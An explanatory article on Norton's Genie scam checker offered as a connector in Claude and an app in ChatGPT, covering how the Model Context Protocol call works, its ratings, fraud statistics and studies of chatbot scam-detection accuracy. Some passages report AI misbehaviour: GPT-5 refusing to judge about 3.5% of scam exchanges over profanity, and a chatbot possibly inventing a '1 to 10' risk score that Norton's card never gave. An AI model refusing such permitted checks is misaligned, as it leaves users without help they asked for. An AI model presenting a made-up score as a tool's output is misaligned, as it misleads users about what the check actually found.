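# Norton's scam checker in ChatGPT and Claude

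## What did Norton launch, and when?

Norton Genie is an automated scam detector. Users give it a suspicious text or email, and it assesses whether the message is a scam, with reasons and advice about what to do next. Since 2026, people have been able to use Genie inside two AI chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, without opening any Norton product. Norton is a consumer security brand best known for antivirus software. Its parent company, Gen Digital (Gen), is listed on the Nasdaq. Gen (2026) names Avast, LifeLock and MoneyLion among its other brands.

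The classic use for such a tool is checking for phishing, in which a message or website imitates a trusted sender, such as a bank or delivery firm, to obtain passwords, payment details or money. In other scams, a stranger offers a job, an investment or a friendship without impersonating anyone in particular, and asks for money later.

ChatGPT and Claude each reach Genie through an add-on that lets the chatbot send a request to an outside service and use the reply. Anthropic calls this add-on a connector, and Norton uses the same word for the Claude version. In ChatGPT, it is called an app.

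### What a user can do now

A Claude user switches the Norton connector on once, in Claude's settings, and can then paste in a suspicious text and ask whether it is real. According to Norton's *FAQ*, the connector can assess messages, emails, links, domains, phone numbers and images. In ChatGPT, the user connects the Norton app and starts a question with "@Norton". When Gen (2026) announced the ChatGPT version, its examples of typical questions included whether to click the link in a text about a missed delivery, whether an email threatening to lock an account is a scam, and whether an online deal is real. In both chatbots, Norton examines the wording of the message as well as any link in it.

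The Claude version also works on a phone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Product showcase*, describes trying it on an iPhone in late November by sending Claude a screenshot from the Photos app. The connector offered three tools. One checks links, messages, emails and phone numbers for scams, another gives advice on threats and what to do after an incident, and the third provides support for Norton products. Users can set permissions for each tool separately. In its FAQ, Norton also invites Claude users to ask which of its products might protect them.

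Norton's scam checker costs nothing extra in either chatbot. Norton offers the connector to both free and paid Claude users. At the March launch, Gen listed the ChatGPT app as available on the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise tiers, wherever those tiers support apps. Users need to log in to the chatbot, but Claude users do not need a Norton account, and Norton's set-up steps for ChatGPT do not include a Norton sign-in. OpenAI warns that using an app may count towards the limits of a user's ChatGPT plan.

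The connector does not require a paid Norton subscription, although Gizmodo's *Claude and ChatGPT Just Got a Scam Detector* (2026) could suggest otherwise because it recommends the connector as an easy addition for existing subscribers. The article, a shopping piece on a site that earns affiliate commissions, gave US starting prices in July of $2.50 a month for AntiVirus Plus on one device and $4.17 a month for Norton 360 Deluxe on five.

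ChatGPT users may have trouble finding the right menu. In its guide to the ChatGPT version, last modified on 5 March, Norton (2026) directs them to "Apps" in the left-hand panel. OpenAI has since moved app management to a settings page called "Plugins", and only very old versions of its phone app still show the former name. Availability also varies by region and plan, and workplace administrators can turn an app off.

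### Two ways to be wrong

A scam checker can make two kinds of error: it can miss a real scam, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine message. The miss rate is the share of real scams it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine messages it flags.

Suppose someone runs 100 scams and 100 genuine messages through a checker (the numbers are invented). It passes 10 of the scams as safe and flags 4 of the genuine messages, so its miss rate is 10% and its false alarm rate is 4%. An advertiser could truthfully call it 93% accurate, but that would hide the miss rate, which matters most to a person about to send money. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that flagged everything would never miss a scam and would be useless. After a miss, a user may lose savings while feeling reassured, whereas a false alarm might lead them to ignore a real bank's warning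 or just let a parcel go back to the depot.

According to Norton's FAQ, the Claude connector typically rates an item as "Safe", "Malicious or Suspicious", or "Unknown". Norton uses "Unknown" when it lacks the data to analyse an item, and recommends that the user leave the item alone. If a scam is rated "Unknown", the tool has neither labelled it safe nor detected it, so anyone who tests Genie has to decide how to score that result.

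### From phone app to chatbot

Genie is older than either chatbot version. Gen (2023) released it on 25 July 2023 as a free early-access service, on the web and for the iPhone, in Australia, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Users could already upload a screenshot or paste in the text of a message, get an immediate opinion, and ask follow-up questions. Gen said the underlying AI was trained on millions of scam messages. Gen released an Android version that September, announcing it on the 20th alongside its *Norton Consumer Cyber Safety Pulse Report* (2023).

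In February 2025 Norton built Genie into its paid plans. The web address of the US announcement, which Norton (2025) cited in a later release for Mexico, contains the date 19 February; the New Zealand version is dated 20 February. Users had to ask the original Genie to check a message, but some of the new features worked automatically. Norton (2025) described Safe SMS, which looks for scams in text messages by analysing the meaning of their words, and Safe Web, which covers browsing and shopping. Some US customers on the more expensive plans that include LifeLock, Gen's identity protection brand, also got Safe Email, which scans emails before the user opens them, and Safe Call, which blocks or labels scam calls. The original Genie became one of the features in these plans, under the name Genie Scam AI Assistant.

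The ChatGPT and Claude versions of Norton's scam checker kept only the question-and-answer part. Gen announced the ChatGPT app on 4 March 2026. Gen (2026) announced the Claude connector on 30 June, and it was available on every Claude tier from the start.

Norton launched Genie in Claude on 1 July, almost four months after ChatGPT users got it. Most of the press covered the Claude launch the next day. Hale (2026), in *This new tool can let you ask Claude*, and Salivio (2026), in *Norton adds scam checks to Claude across all tiers*, both put Claude in the headline. Gizmodo's headline names both chatbots as if they had received the detector together, though the article separates the two launches.

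The ChatGPT version launched publicly in March, and Gen announced it on the 4th. Gizmodo separates the ChatGPT and Claude launches but wrongly dates the first to February. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT and Claude just got a powerful new scam detector* gives the same month. The only sign of February in Norton's own material is the document number on its ChatGPT help page, which looks like a timestamp for 19 February. But the number on the Claude help page looks like 15 June, about two weeks before the Claude launch, so these numbers probably show when someone at Norton began drafting the pages. The app may have been in ChatGPT's directory for a few days before the announcement.

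The other error is that Tom's Guide credits Anthropic with giving Claude "a massive upgrade" in scam detection. The connector and the scam analysis behind it are Norton's, and Gen's announcement quotes a Gen executive and nobody from Anthropic. Anthropic supplies Claude and the catalogue where users find the add-on. The catalogue lists connectors from outside developers as well as Anthropic's own. Each has a label showing how much review it has had, which doesn't mean Anthropic made it. Anthropic's *Connectors directory* explains that the company reviews "verified" connectors for security, reliability and compatibility, while "community" connectors only have to pass automated checks.

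The connector could be confused with a later Norton product that has a similar name. On 28 October 2026 Norton (2026) announced Safe AI, a set of protections inside its Norton 360 software. Safe AI monitors what chatbot apps such as ChatGPT and Claude do on a person's device, blocks actions the person did not intend, and lets the person decide which files an AI tool may open. It protects the user from threats that come through the chatbot, while the connector lets the user ask the chatbot about possible scams that arrived elsewhere, in a text or an email.

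### Why people ask a chatbot about scams

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including other agencies and companies. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress on 25 March, puts reported losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion from 3 million reports, up from just over $12 billion from 2.6 million reports in 2024. Losses grew faster than the number of reports, and the FTC attributes the rise in losses since 2020 largely to more people losing $100,000 or more at a time. In a release on 15 June, the FTC rounded the 2025 total to $16 billion and called it the highest on record.

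Those are only the reported losses. The FTC cites research from 2021 in which just 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Adjusting for underreporting, the agency estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, roughly sixteen times the reported sum. That figure is the top of a very wide range rather than a measurement. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reported in October that the latest estimates for people aged 60 and over also vary widely. This group reported $3 billion in losses for 2025, and the FTC puts the real cost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method.

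Imposter scams, in which the scammer poses as a business, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts, are the most common type. They made up nearly one in three reports in 2025 and cost people $3.5 billion. Investment scams cost far more, $7.9 billion, or about half of all losses. Among people who said how the scammer had reached them, text messages were the most common method, but contacts through social media led to the largest total losses, over $2 billion. Nearly 30% of those who lost money told the FTC (2026) that the scam had started on social media.

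In 2023, Gen attributed over 75% of all digital threats to scams, phishing and other manipulation of people. For 2025, it put the share from scams, phishing and fake advertisements at more than 90%. The two figures cover slightly different categories, and Gen sells protection against these threats, so the FTC's dollar figures are a better guide to the size of the harm.

Many people were already taking suspicious messages to chatbots before Norton launched its scam checker. OpenAI's September 2025 newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributes around 15 million ChatGPT messages a month worldwide to "scam checks". The figure comes from Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at OpenAI, who also estimated that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. OpenAI's *Scam operations*, published on 1 October 2025, makes a slightly weaker claim, that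 people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to" three times more often than others use it for scams.

Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, more than a year old, and the company didn't explain how it counted. One worried person may send five messages about a single email, so messages can outnumber checks. The ratio presumably depends on how many of the scammers OpenAI managed to recognise. It also makes OpenAI look good in a report about criminals using its product. The estimates are decent evidence that the habit exists on a large scale, but weak evidence for any exact number.

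The same newsletter includes a September 2025 poll by TrueDot, which asked 1,034 American adults about scams and AI, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older respondents had. When asked about a free, simple tool for spotting scams, 67% of all respondents and 64% of older ones said they would be likely to use it.

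## What happens between pasting a message and getting a verdict?

Norton's FAQ for Claude users includes a sample text message to ask about. It begins "Your package is held" and asks for a $2.99 fee, payable through a bit.ly link. Bit.ly shortens web addresses, so the link doesn't show where it leads. The request is plausible because couriers do sometimes collect small customs charges before delivery, and someone waiting for a parcel could easily pay.

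Suppose that person pastes the text into Claude instead and asks whether it is a scam. Claude can assess the text itself, but Genie runs on Norton's computers, so Claude has to send the text there and wait for Genie's verdict.

### From the chat to Norton

Claude communicates with Norton's system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting chatbots to outside services. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Openai Apps and how they will work (has it been disclosed)* pointed out that ChatGPT's apps use MCP too.

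Under the Model Context Protocol, an outside service runs a server that offers one or more tools, and each tool does a particular job. For the package text, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Claude asks Norton's server for a list of its tools. The list gives each tool's name and the input it needs, and usually a description of what the tool does.
2. The user asks about the text. The language model behind Claude compares the question with the list and picks the scam check.
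3. Claude sends a tool call, which is a single request containing the name of the tool and the material to check.
4. Norton's server analyses the material and returns a result.
5. Claude displays the result and can add a comment of its own.

Claude's model decides whether to call Norton's tool, and the protocol doesn't require it to check every suspicious message. The model also writes the input, and the protocol doesn't require it to copy the user's text word for word. If Claude shortened the package text or dropped the link, Norton would judge the altered version. The specification recommends that chatbots show users the input before sending it, mainly to avoid sharing private data by accident, but doesn't require it.

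Norton's server also doesn't receive the rest of the chat. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol (2026) is that a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the chatbot. This is good for privacy, but it can leave Genie without a useful clue. If the user mentioned earlier that they hadn't ordered anything, Genie receives that fact only if Claude includes it in the call.

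Sometimes the call fails, perhaps because Norton's server is down or the input is in the wrong format. The server can return an error, which the chatbot should pass to its model so the model can correct the request and try again. If that fails too, the chatbot can still assess the package text from its own knowledge, without Norton.

### Three tools, three permissions

PromptArmor's *Norton Connector Risk*, a page from a company that monitors the risks of AI add-ons, gives the technical names of the connector's three tools:

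- `cybersafety_scam_check` is the one that the package text needs.
- `cybersafety_threat_advisor` suits a question such as what to do after typing a card number into a fake courier's website.
- `product_kb_support` helps with setting up and troubleshooting Norton's products.

PromptArmor also lists four other entries, including "message" and "troubleshooting". These look more like keywords than tools, and Pogorelec saw no sign that they were separate tools.

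Anthropic labels the permission options for each tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". According to Rentman, which has its own Claude connector, Claude can use an allowed tool whenever it seems relevant, has to ask before using one that needs approval, and can't use a blocked one. Someone who wants scam checks but no help with Norton software could allow the first tool and block the third.

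Norton tells users to choose "Always allow" during set-up. This makes a check quicker, so a worried person is less likely to give up halfway. It also removes the pause in which they might notice that Claude is about to send another company a message containing their address or account number. Users who want that pause can have Claude ask for approval instead, or switch the connector off for a single conversation.

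### "@Norton" in ChatGPT and plain questions in Claude

The "@Norton" tag names the app, so ChatGPT doesn't have to infer which app the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a user can also pick an app from the "+" menu or describe the task.

Norton's sample questions for Claude contain no tag, and the one about the package doesn't mention Norton, so Claude has to notice that the connector fits. According to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, Claude can bring in a connected app that matches the conversation without the user naming it. If two connected apps could do the job, Claude shows both and lets the user choose. Someone who had also connected another security company's scam checker would presumably have to pick one.

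If a user asks only "Is this a scam?", Claude may answer without running Norton's scam check. Norton hasn't published how often Claude calls the check in response to that question alone. Asking for the Norton connector by name, as Pogorelec did, is harder to remember but safer in either chatbot.

ChatGPT's permissions also work a little differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings based on a request's type and risk: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and, for some apps, allow everything. A scam check doesn't change anything in the user's accounts, so it would probably count as low-risk. But OpenAI says sharing sensitive personal or financial information may need extra review, so a pasted message containing bank details could trigger an approval request when a link alone would not.

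### Reading the message and following the link

Norton doesn't say whether Genie analyses the wording or the link first, or does both at the same time.

Gen says Genie checks a message's wording for urgency, impersonation, requests for sensitive information and other manipulation tactics. The package text shows some of these signs, though not overwhelmingly. The sender poses as a courier without naming one. There is no deadline, but a held parcel puts some pressure on the person waiting for it. The fee is only $2.99, but paying it would mean entering card details on whatever page the link opens. A genuine customs notice could look much the same, so the wording alone may not show whether the message is a scam.

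The link analysis tries to find where the bit.ly address leads. Norton says the connector expands a short link to its full address and then follows any redirects, which send a browser from one address to another. Scammers can chain several redirects to hide the final page. Genie also inspects the destination site and rates it on its reputation, the history of its domain (the core of a web address, such as norton.com), the tone of reviews and any known signs of fraud.

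Norton doesn't say what domain history includes, but the domain's age is probably part of it. A large courier will have used the same domain for many years, whereas a scammer may have registered one last week. Reviews probably help more with online shops than with a fake courier page that exists for three days and has no customers. Link checks give Genie evidence that a reader of the text message doesn't have, though this doesn't show that they make the verdict more accurate.

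The most detailed public account of how Genie works is a 2024 customer story from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, titled *Gen Achieves over 90% Accuracy for Norton Genie Scam Detection*. It describes the original app. If a user submitted an image, Genie extracted the words with optical character recognition. It then corrected the text, pulled out any web addresses and assessed the message, choosing among more than ten types of scam. Gen built these steps as separate components so that different teams could change one without affecting the others.

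AWS put its side of the response time at a second or less, "excluding LLM calls". So in 2024 Genie was using at least one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. If it still is, a check in Claude involves one language model passing a message to a system that contains another.

#### Screenshots and other languages

A screenshot is convenient on a phone, but it may not show the web address needed for link analysis. A screenshot of the package text would work because the link is visible in the message. A typical marketing email instead has a button marked something like "Renew now", and a picture of the button doesn't contain the address behind it.

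Pogorelec submitted a screenshot of a Black Friday email and got a "safe" verdict. The reasons she reports all came from the wording, which was standard marketing language with no suspicious urgency or requests for sensitive information. In its ChatGPT guide, Norton advises users to share the full message, including any links or attachments. Norton's *How to spot scams before you click* adds that users should describe what the sender wants them to do and remove irrelevant personal details.

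Norton hasn't published the input format for the chatbot versions, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot or Norton reads the text in a screenshot. Claude can read text in images, so it might send Norton a transcript or the image itself. If Claude transcribes the text and makes a mistake in a web address, Genie will check the wrong site.

In another test, Pogorelec submitted a screenshot of a text message in Croatian, supposedly from Croatia's interior ministry, about an unpaid speeding fine. Norton's card identified it as an extortion scam. Yet according to Gen's App Store listing for the separate Genie app, the app doesn't evaluate scams in languages other than English, although it can still analyse a submission that includes a web address. Perhaps the version behind the connector handles more languages, or the listing is out of date. Or perhaps Claude translated the message before sending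 it, in which case the verdict depended partly on Claude.

### What comes back

The three ratings in Norton's FAQ would mean different things for the person waiting for the parcel:

| Rating | Norton's definition | What it would mean for the package text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The item is legitimate and safe to proceed with | The courier's request is genuine |
| Malicious or Suspicious | The item is malicious and unsafe to visit or interact with | The user should not click, pay or reply |
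| Unknown | Norton doesn't have enough data to analyse the item | The request may or may not be genuine, and the user should leave it alone |

The FAQ doesn't give the rating for its own example. It would probably be "Malicious or Suspicious", but Norton may well have invented the bit.ly address, and it hasn't explained how Genie rates a message when the wording looks bad and the link leads nowhere. Genie could flag the message for its wording or rate it "Unknown".

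The middle category in the table is also odd. Norton groups "suspicious" with "malicious" and defines both as malicious, though "suspicious" normally means only that there are grounds for doubt. In its launch announcements, Norton uses another scale, on which an item can look safe, risky or like a scam. Norton hasn't said how "risky" fits into the FAQ's three ratings.

In Claude, Pogorelec's results appeared on a card in the conversation that gave a classification, a confidence level, a diagnosis, a detailed explanation and recommendations. Norton classified the speeding fine as an extortion scam with high confidence. The explanation pointed to the government impersonation, official-sounding language, references to legislation and growing urgency. Norton recommended checking for fines on the ministry's official website and not clicking, replying or paying.

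The advice can be more cautious than the rating. Norton classified the Black Friday email as safe with high confidence, then recommended visiting the company's official website rather than clicking the buttons in the email. The FAQ defines a safe item as one the user can proceed with. Going to the official site is still better, especially if Genie had only a screenshot and couldn't examine the buttons' links. Similarly, someone who receives the package text can open the courier's own website and type in the tracking number.

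### Where Norton's verdict ends and the chatbot's begins

The card belongs to Norton. Claude and ChatGPT can display such cards through MCP Apps, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in January as the protocol's first official extension. A tool's description can point to a small web page on the provider's server. The chatbot fetches that page and typically shows it in a sealed frame, which keeps the page's code away from the rest of the chat window, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* says the connector's developer is responsible for what appears there.

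The chatbot writes the text outside the card. In ChatGPT, the model reads the main part of a tool's result word for word, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, while some data can go only to the card. ChatGPT then writes a follow-up, which should be short and not repeat the card under OpenAI's guideline, but a developer in the forum thread *Control message after app tool call* found it "often anything but short". When that developer's app returned a set of products, ChatGPT filtered, ranked and recommended them without being asked.

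The chatbot can add to a scam check in the same way. Norton's card might rate the package text as suspicious, and the chatbot might write underneath that small customs fees are common and the user could ring the courier. That may be sensible, but it isn't part of Norton's verdict. The chatbot may also disagree with Norton, and its answer may draw on parts of the conversation that Norton never received.

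Some of the prompts Tom's Guide suggests for the Norton tool make it hard to tell Norton's output from the chatbot's. In one, the user asks for a risk score from 1 to 10. Pogorelec describes a confidence level on Norton's card but no such score, so a chatbot that answers "8 out of 10" has probably made up the number. In another, the user asks what would happen if someone replied to the scammer. The chatbot could answer that from general knowledge, Norton's advice tool, or both.

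The card is the best sign that Norton took part, but a missing card doesn't prove that it didn't. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owner can disable the calls that produce cards while leaving a connector's text results available. An employee might then get Norton's findings only in Claude's words, with nothing visible to separate them from Claude's own comments. Asking Claude to state Norton's rating separately would help, although Claude would still be reporting it.

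### What Norton hasn't published

Norton hasn't named the model or models behind Genie in the chatbot versions. Gen referred only to "advanced AI" at the 2023 launch. The AWS account doesn't name a model either, and it describes Gen as constantly reconsidering which language models to use, so Genie may no longer use the model it started with.

Gen is almost as vague about the training data. It cites millions of scam messages but doesn't separate emails from texts. According to AWS, Gen had only limited samples of text-message scams when it began building Genie in 2023, and needed to generate more data to improve Genie's performance. Both accounts can be true if most of the millions were emails. Gen has had three years since then to collect more texts, but it hasn't said how many it now has.

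Norton also hasn't published any thresholds for Genie's verdicts. Many detectors give each message a score and flag everything above a cut-off. If the package text scored 60 out of 100 (an invented number), a detector with a cut-off of 50 would flag it, but one with a cut-off of 70 wouldn't. Lowering the cut-off reduces the miss rate but usually raises the false alarm rate. Norton hasn't said whether Genie works this way, or how it combines the two analyses when harmless wording comes with a bad link.

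Norton has not published a number for "high confidence." It could mean that 99 of every 100 messages with that label are scams, or 80 of every 100. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to pay $2.99, but it matters a good deal to someone about to ignore what might be a real fine. Norton also has not said whether "high" means the same thing on a "safe" card as on a scam card.

Any of this can change without the user noticing. Norton operates the connector's server, and Anthropic warns that developers can alter their tools even after Anthropic has reviewed them. If a user pasted in the same package text six months later, a different model with different cut-offs could assess it, and the verdict could still appear on an identical-looking card.

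## How well do chatbots recognise scams without Norton?

Claude and ChatGPT can give an opinion on a suspicious message without calling Norton's tool. If that opinion were nearly always right, there would be little reason to add the tool. Ken Colburn, who runs the computer services company Data Doctors, told readers to skip dedicated scam-detector apps and use a free chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in an August 2026 column for WTOP, a Washington news station.

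Colburn finds most of those apps disappointing. Some push people into expensive subscriptions or collect their data, and some return a vague, unexplained "safe or unsafe" score. A chatbot already works on a phone, tablet or computer, and it can give reasons. He suggests asking it what the sender wants, what could happen if the user went along with it, and which details are red flags, instead of asking "Is this a scam?" He expects the answers to calm people down and help them recognise the next scam themselves.

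Some of those complaints don't apply to Norton's connector, which costs nothing extra, runs inside the chatbot and explains its verdicts. Colburn also argues that a chatbot doesn't need to open a link, because a misspelt brand name or an odd domain ending is visible in the address. Checking the address doesn't help much with a shortened link like the one in Norton's package text.

Colburn warns that AI can be wrong, though he doesn't say how often, and that nobody should take "looks legitimate" as permission to send money or log in. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had seen ChatGPT help people correctly identify scams from every operation its report covered. So ChatGPT can recognise a good range of real scams. But OpenAI's statement would be true even if ChatGPT had helped only one person per operation and wrongly reassured many others.

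The figures on the quality of chatbots' advice are firmer. *HelpBench* (2026) tested 18 models on privacy, safety and security advice, with each model answering 450 questions five times. GPT 5.0 scored 87% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84%. These results support Colburn's idea of treating the chatbot as a coach, especially for questions about what to do next. But a model that gives good general advice about phishing can still misjudge a particular email.

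### The most recent tests

Most published error rates are for models that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini no longer use by default. AI has improved quickly, so current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the old figures can't show how many fewer.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, November 2026) is one of the few tests with recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight version of Gemini, classified 76.2% of 1,500 emails correctly. All four systems in the test caught at least 92% of the phishing emails, but 29% to 35% of the emails each one flagged were genuine.

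However, those systems received only the sender's address, the subject line and a few other details, such as the email's length, an urgency score and the number of spelling mistakes. They did not receive the body of the email. A person who pastes a whole email into Claude gives it far more information, so the 76.2% is a poor guide to the results they would get.

F-Secure, which sells security software, ran a test much closer to everyday use. In *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, Squire describes 35 scam scenarios, each in four versions with progressively more warning signs. One scenario begins with a plain question about how to use a Bitcoin ATM. In the last version, the user has just received a text saying they owe tax and wants to pay it at the ATM before a penalty arrives.

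Squire gave every version to ChatGPT and Gemini three times, which produced 840 answers. Claude then scored each answer from 0 (help with no caution) to 4 (an answer that led with a warning and explained how to stay safe). Squire found that Claude's scores agreed strongly with those of human judges.

When a question contained all the warning signs, the two chatbots flagged the scam about 95% of the time, even though the user hadn't asked whether it was one. In one scenario they missed, the user wanted a quicker way to scratch the silver coating off 20 gift cards to read the codes to a man over the phone. Both chatbots offered scratching tips in every run, although reading gift card codes to a stranger is a very common way to lose money.

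In another scenario, about a job reshipping parcels, ChatGPT scored 0, 4 and 4 on three identical attempts. Such jobs often involve handling stolen goods or money for criminals. One of the three answers contained no warning, and most people would ask only once.

About one in five harmless questions also drew a warning. Squire considers this mostly a good thing, and an unnecessary line about tax scams barely inconveniences the reader. It would matter more if people got so used to the warnings that they stopped reading them.

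Squire found that adding "Could this be a scam?" reliably made the chatbots more protective. Anyone who pastes in a text and asks about it is already doing that, so they might get better results than the 95% figure. But Squire's users described the warning signs themselves, and scammers try to leave those signs out. The article doesn't give the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the results are hard to date.

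A chatbot can itself direct shoppers to risky sites. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to shop for about 151 brands, with questions about the brands' top sellers and regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of the sites impersonated real retailers and others sold knock-offs. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning about it. The chatbots might have done better if a shopper had pasted in a shop's web address and asked whether the shop was real, but Podqi didn't test that.

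### 175,430 scam exchanges from Reddit

The largest test of pasting a message into a chatbot and asking whether it is a scam used older models. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected screenshots posted to four Reddit forums about scams between June 2020 and December 2025. They extracted the text and joined continuing conversations, which left 175,430 exchanges. They compared these with Topical-Chat, a public collection of ordinary conversations.

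They wanted to imitate someone with no technical skill, so they used a very simple prompt: "Does this text look like a scam or not?" The model had to reply with only "SCAM" or "NOT SCAM".

They gave the prompt to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, and Mistral Fraud. Mistral Fraud was a general model that a developer had trained further on artificial fraud transcripts.

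GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, an older model, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the genuine conversations. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) found that larger models generally did better, but Llama 4 Scout, which is newer and larger than Llama 3.3, missed more than twice as many scams. Mistral Fraud, the only model built to detect scams, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the genuine conversations, so many that users would soon learn to ignore it.

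Lu and Butler conclude that language models have high false alarm rates, but their results support this only for Mistral Fraud. The other three models had relatively low false alarm rates, and most of their errors were missed scams.

GPT-5 also refused to judge 6,149 of the exchanges, about 3.5%, because they contained profanity or other "inappropriate content". The researchers used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filters may differ from ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT users wouldn't necessarily get the same refusals. A user who gets a refusal at least isn't told that the message is safe.

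The 18.8% figure may overstate how often GPT-5 would have missed a scam in ordinary use, for three reasons. The researchers manually checked a sample of images and found that the text extraction was just over 85% accurate. Two of the four forums are for "scambaiting", in which people string scammers along for fun, and those exchanges may look quite different from a worried customer's messages. Nobody confirmed that each post showed a real scam.

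The forced choice probably matters too. If a stranger has only said hello, the best answer is to say it's too early to tell and explain what to watch for. A chatbot can answer that way in normal use, but Lu and Butler's prompt didn't allow it. Norton's nearest equivalent is its "Unknown" rating.

### Why a toll text is easier than a wrong number

The models were good at recognising fake toll and postal notices, but they struggled with romance scams and messages that seem to have been sent to the wrong number.

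Toll and postal notices are click-based scams, whose first message tries to get the victim to open a link. Scammers send them in bulk and reuse the wording. In one postal scam about a supposed problem with a delivery address, the messages were 96% similar to one another on average, and often only the courier's name changed. A model that has learned to recognise one version should recognise nearly all the others. Even an unfamiliar version has to include a claim, a link and a reason to open it.

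The models misclassified wrong-number scams more than any other type. Like romance scams, these are reply-based, meaning they start a conversation and ask for money or information later. The first message might be "Hi Anna, are we still on for Thursday?", which a real person could easily have sent to the wrong number. Later messages depend on what the victim writes back, so the conversations soon differ from one another.

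Even a better model would find this hard, because the message may not contain the evidence yet. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes how one common type of scam develops. A scammer makes contact through a wrong-number text or a professional network, builds trust over weeks or months, and then casually mentions a profitable investment in cryptocurrency or gold. The victim may see a fake trading dashboard with impressive returns. A request for money at that point can look reasonable to someone who knows the sender, and the clue is in the earlier messages that led to it.

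Adnan and colleagues built a system around that idea. It uses a general language model to keep a running summary of the conversation, including who the sender claims to be. It first assesses the conversation after three messages, then rechecks it every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat looks high. It classified 97.8% of 278 conversations correctly.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Lu and Butler's, because Adnan and colleagues assembled the 278 conversations themselves, and some were written with AI's help. Still, the figure suggests that language models can recognise slow scams when given enough of the exchange. A user who pastes in only the latest message, perhaps a polite request for help with a customs fee, leaves out most of what the chatbot needs.

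Reply-based scams made up about half of the Reddit collection. Posts about them roughly doubled each year, while posts about click-based scams grew 57% a year. Some of that growth may come from people becoming more willing to post about scams. But if it reflects what people receive, reply-based scams, which are the hardest for chatbots to recognise, are becoming a larger share of the scams people face.

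### Genuine messages that look like scams

Llama 3.3's false alarm rate was only 0.5% in Lu and Butler's test, but the genuine messages were easy to recognise. They were chats about everyday subjects, in which people have no reason to mention a frozen account or an unpaid fee. People are likely to paste genuine messages such as bank alerts and customs notices into a chatbot, and the test provides very little evidence of how well Llama 3.3 recognises those.

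*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) used harder comparisons. The scams were Korean National Police Agency transcripts of real fraudulent phone calls. The legitimate conversations included everyday Korean dialogue, financial consultations and simulated calls from police officers to the public, so a chatbot that flags every mention of money or the police would do badly.

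Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged 351 of the 1,426 genuine conversations as scams, or about 25%. GPT-4o flagged 38, just under 3%. (The paper's table lists these errors as "false negatives", but its text makes clear that they were false alarms.) Both models are now old, but the gap between them means that advice to "ask a chatbot" could lead to very different rates of false alarm depending on which chatbot a person uses.

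Kim and colleagues also trained four smaller models on Korean scam data. The two larger ones each flagged only 4 of the same 1,426 conversations. The other two did worse, classifying 86% and 63% of all the conversations correctly, scams included, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 87% for Gemini. Mistral Fraud, which also had specialist training, did terribly, perhaps partly because of its data. It was trained on artificial transcripts and then tested on casual chat, whereas the Korean models were trained on real police cases and genuine conversations, and tested on conversations from the same collection. So a specialist detector such as Norton's could be much better or much worse than a general chatbot.

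Identifying the type of scam was harder than spotting a scam. When the researchers asked models to sort scam texts into seven types, GPT-4o misclassified 327 of 501 texts about overseas payments, and Gemini misclassified 162. These errors would often be harmless, since the advice not to click or pay is the same for most types. But Colburn values the chatbot's explanation as a lesson for next time, and that lesson would be wrong if the chatbot misidentified the type of scam.

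### Phishing emails in four languages

Emails usually contain more text than phone messages, and older models did fairly well with them. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 safe ones. GPT-4o was 95% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and xAI's Grok-3 88%.

In a separate test of languages, Claude reached 97.2% accuracy in English. The sample contained 170 safe emails and only 9 phishing emails, so a checker that labelled every email safe would still have been 95% accurate. Claude caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 4 of the safe ones, a false alarm rate of 2.4%.

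The researchers then had the same emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The false alarm rates rose for all three models:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

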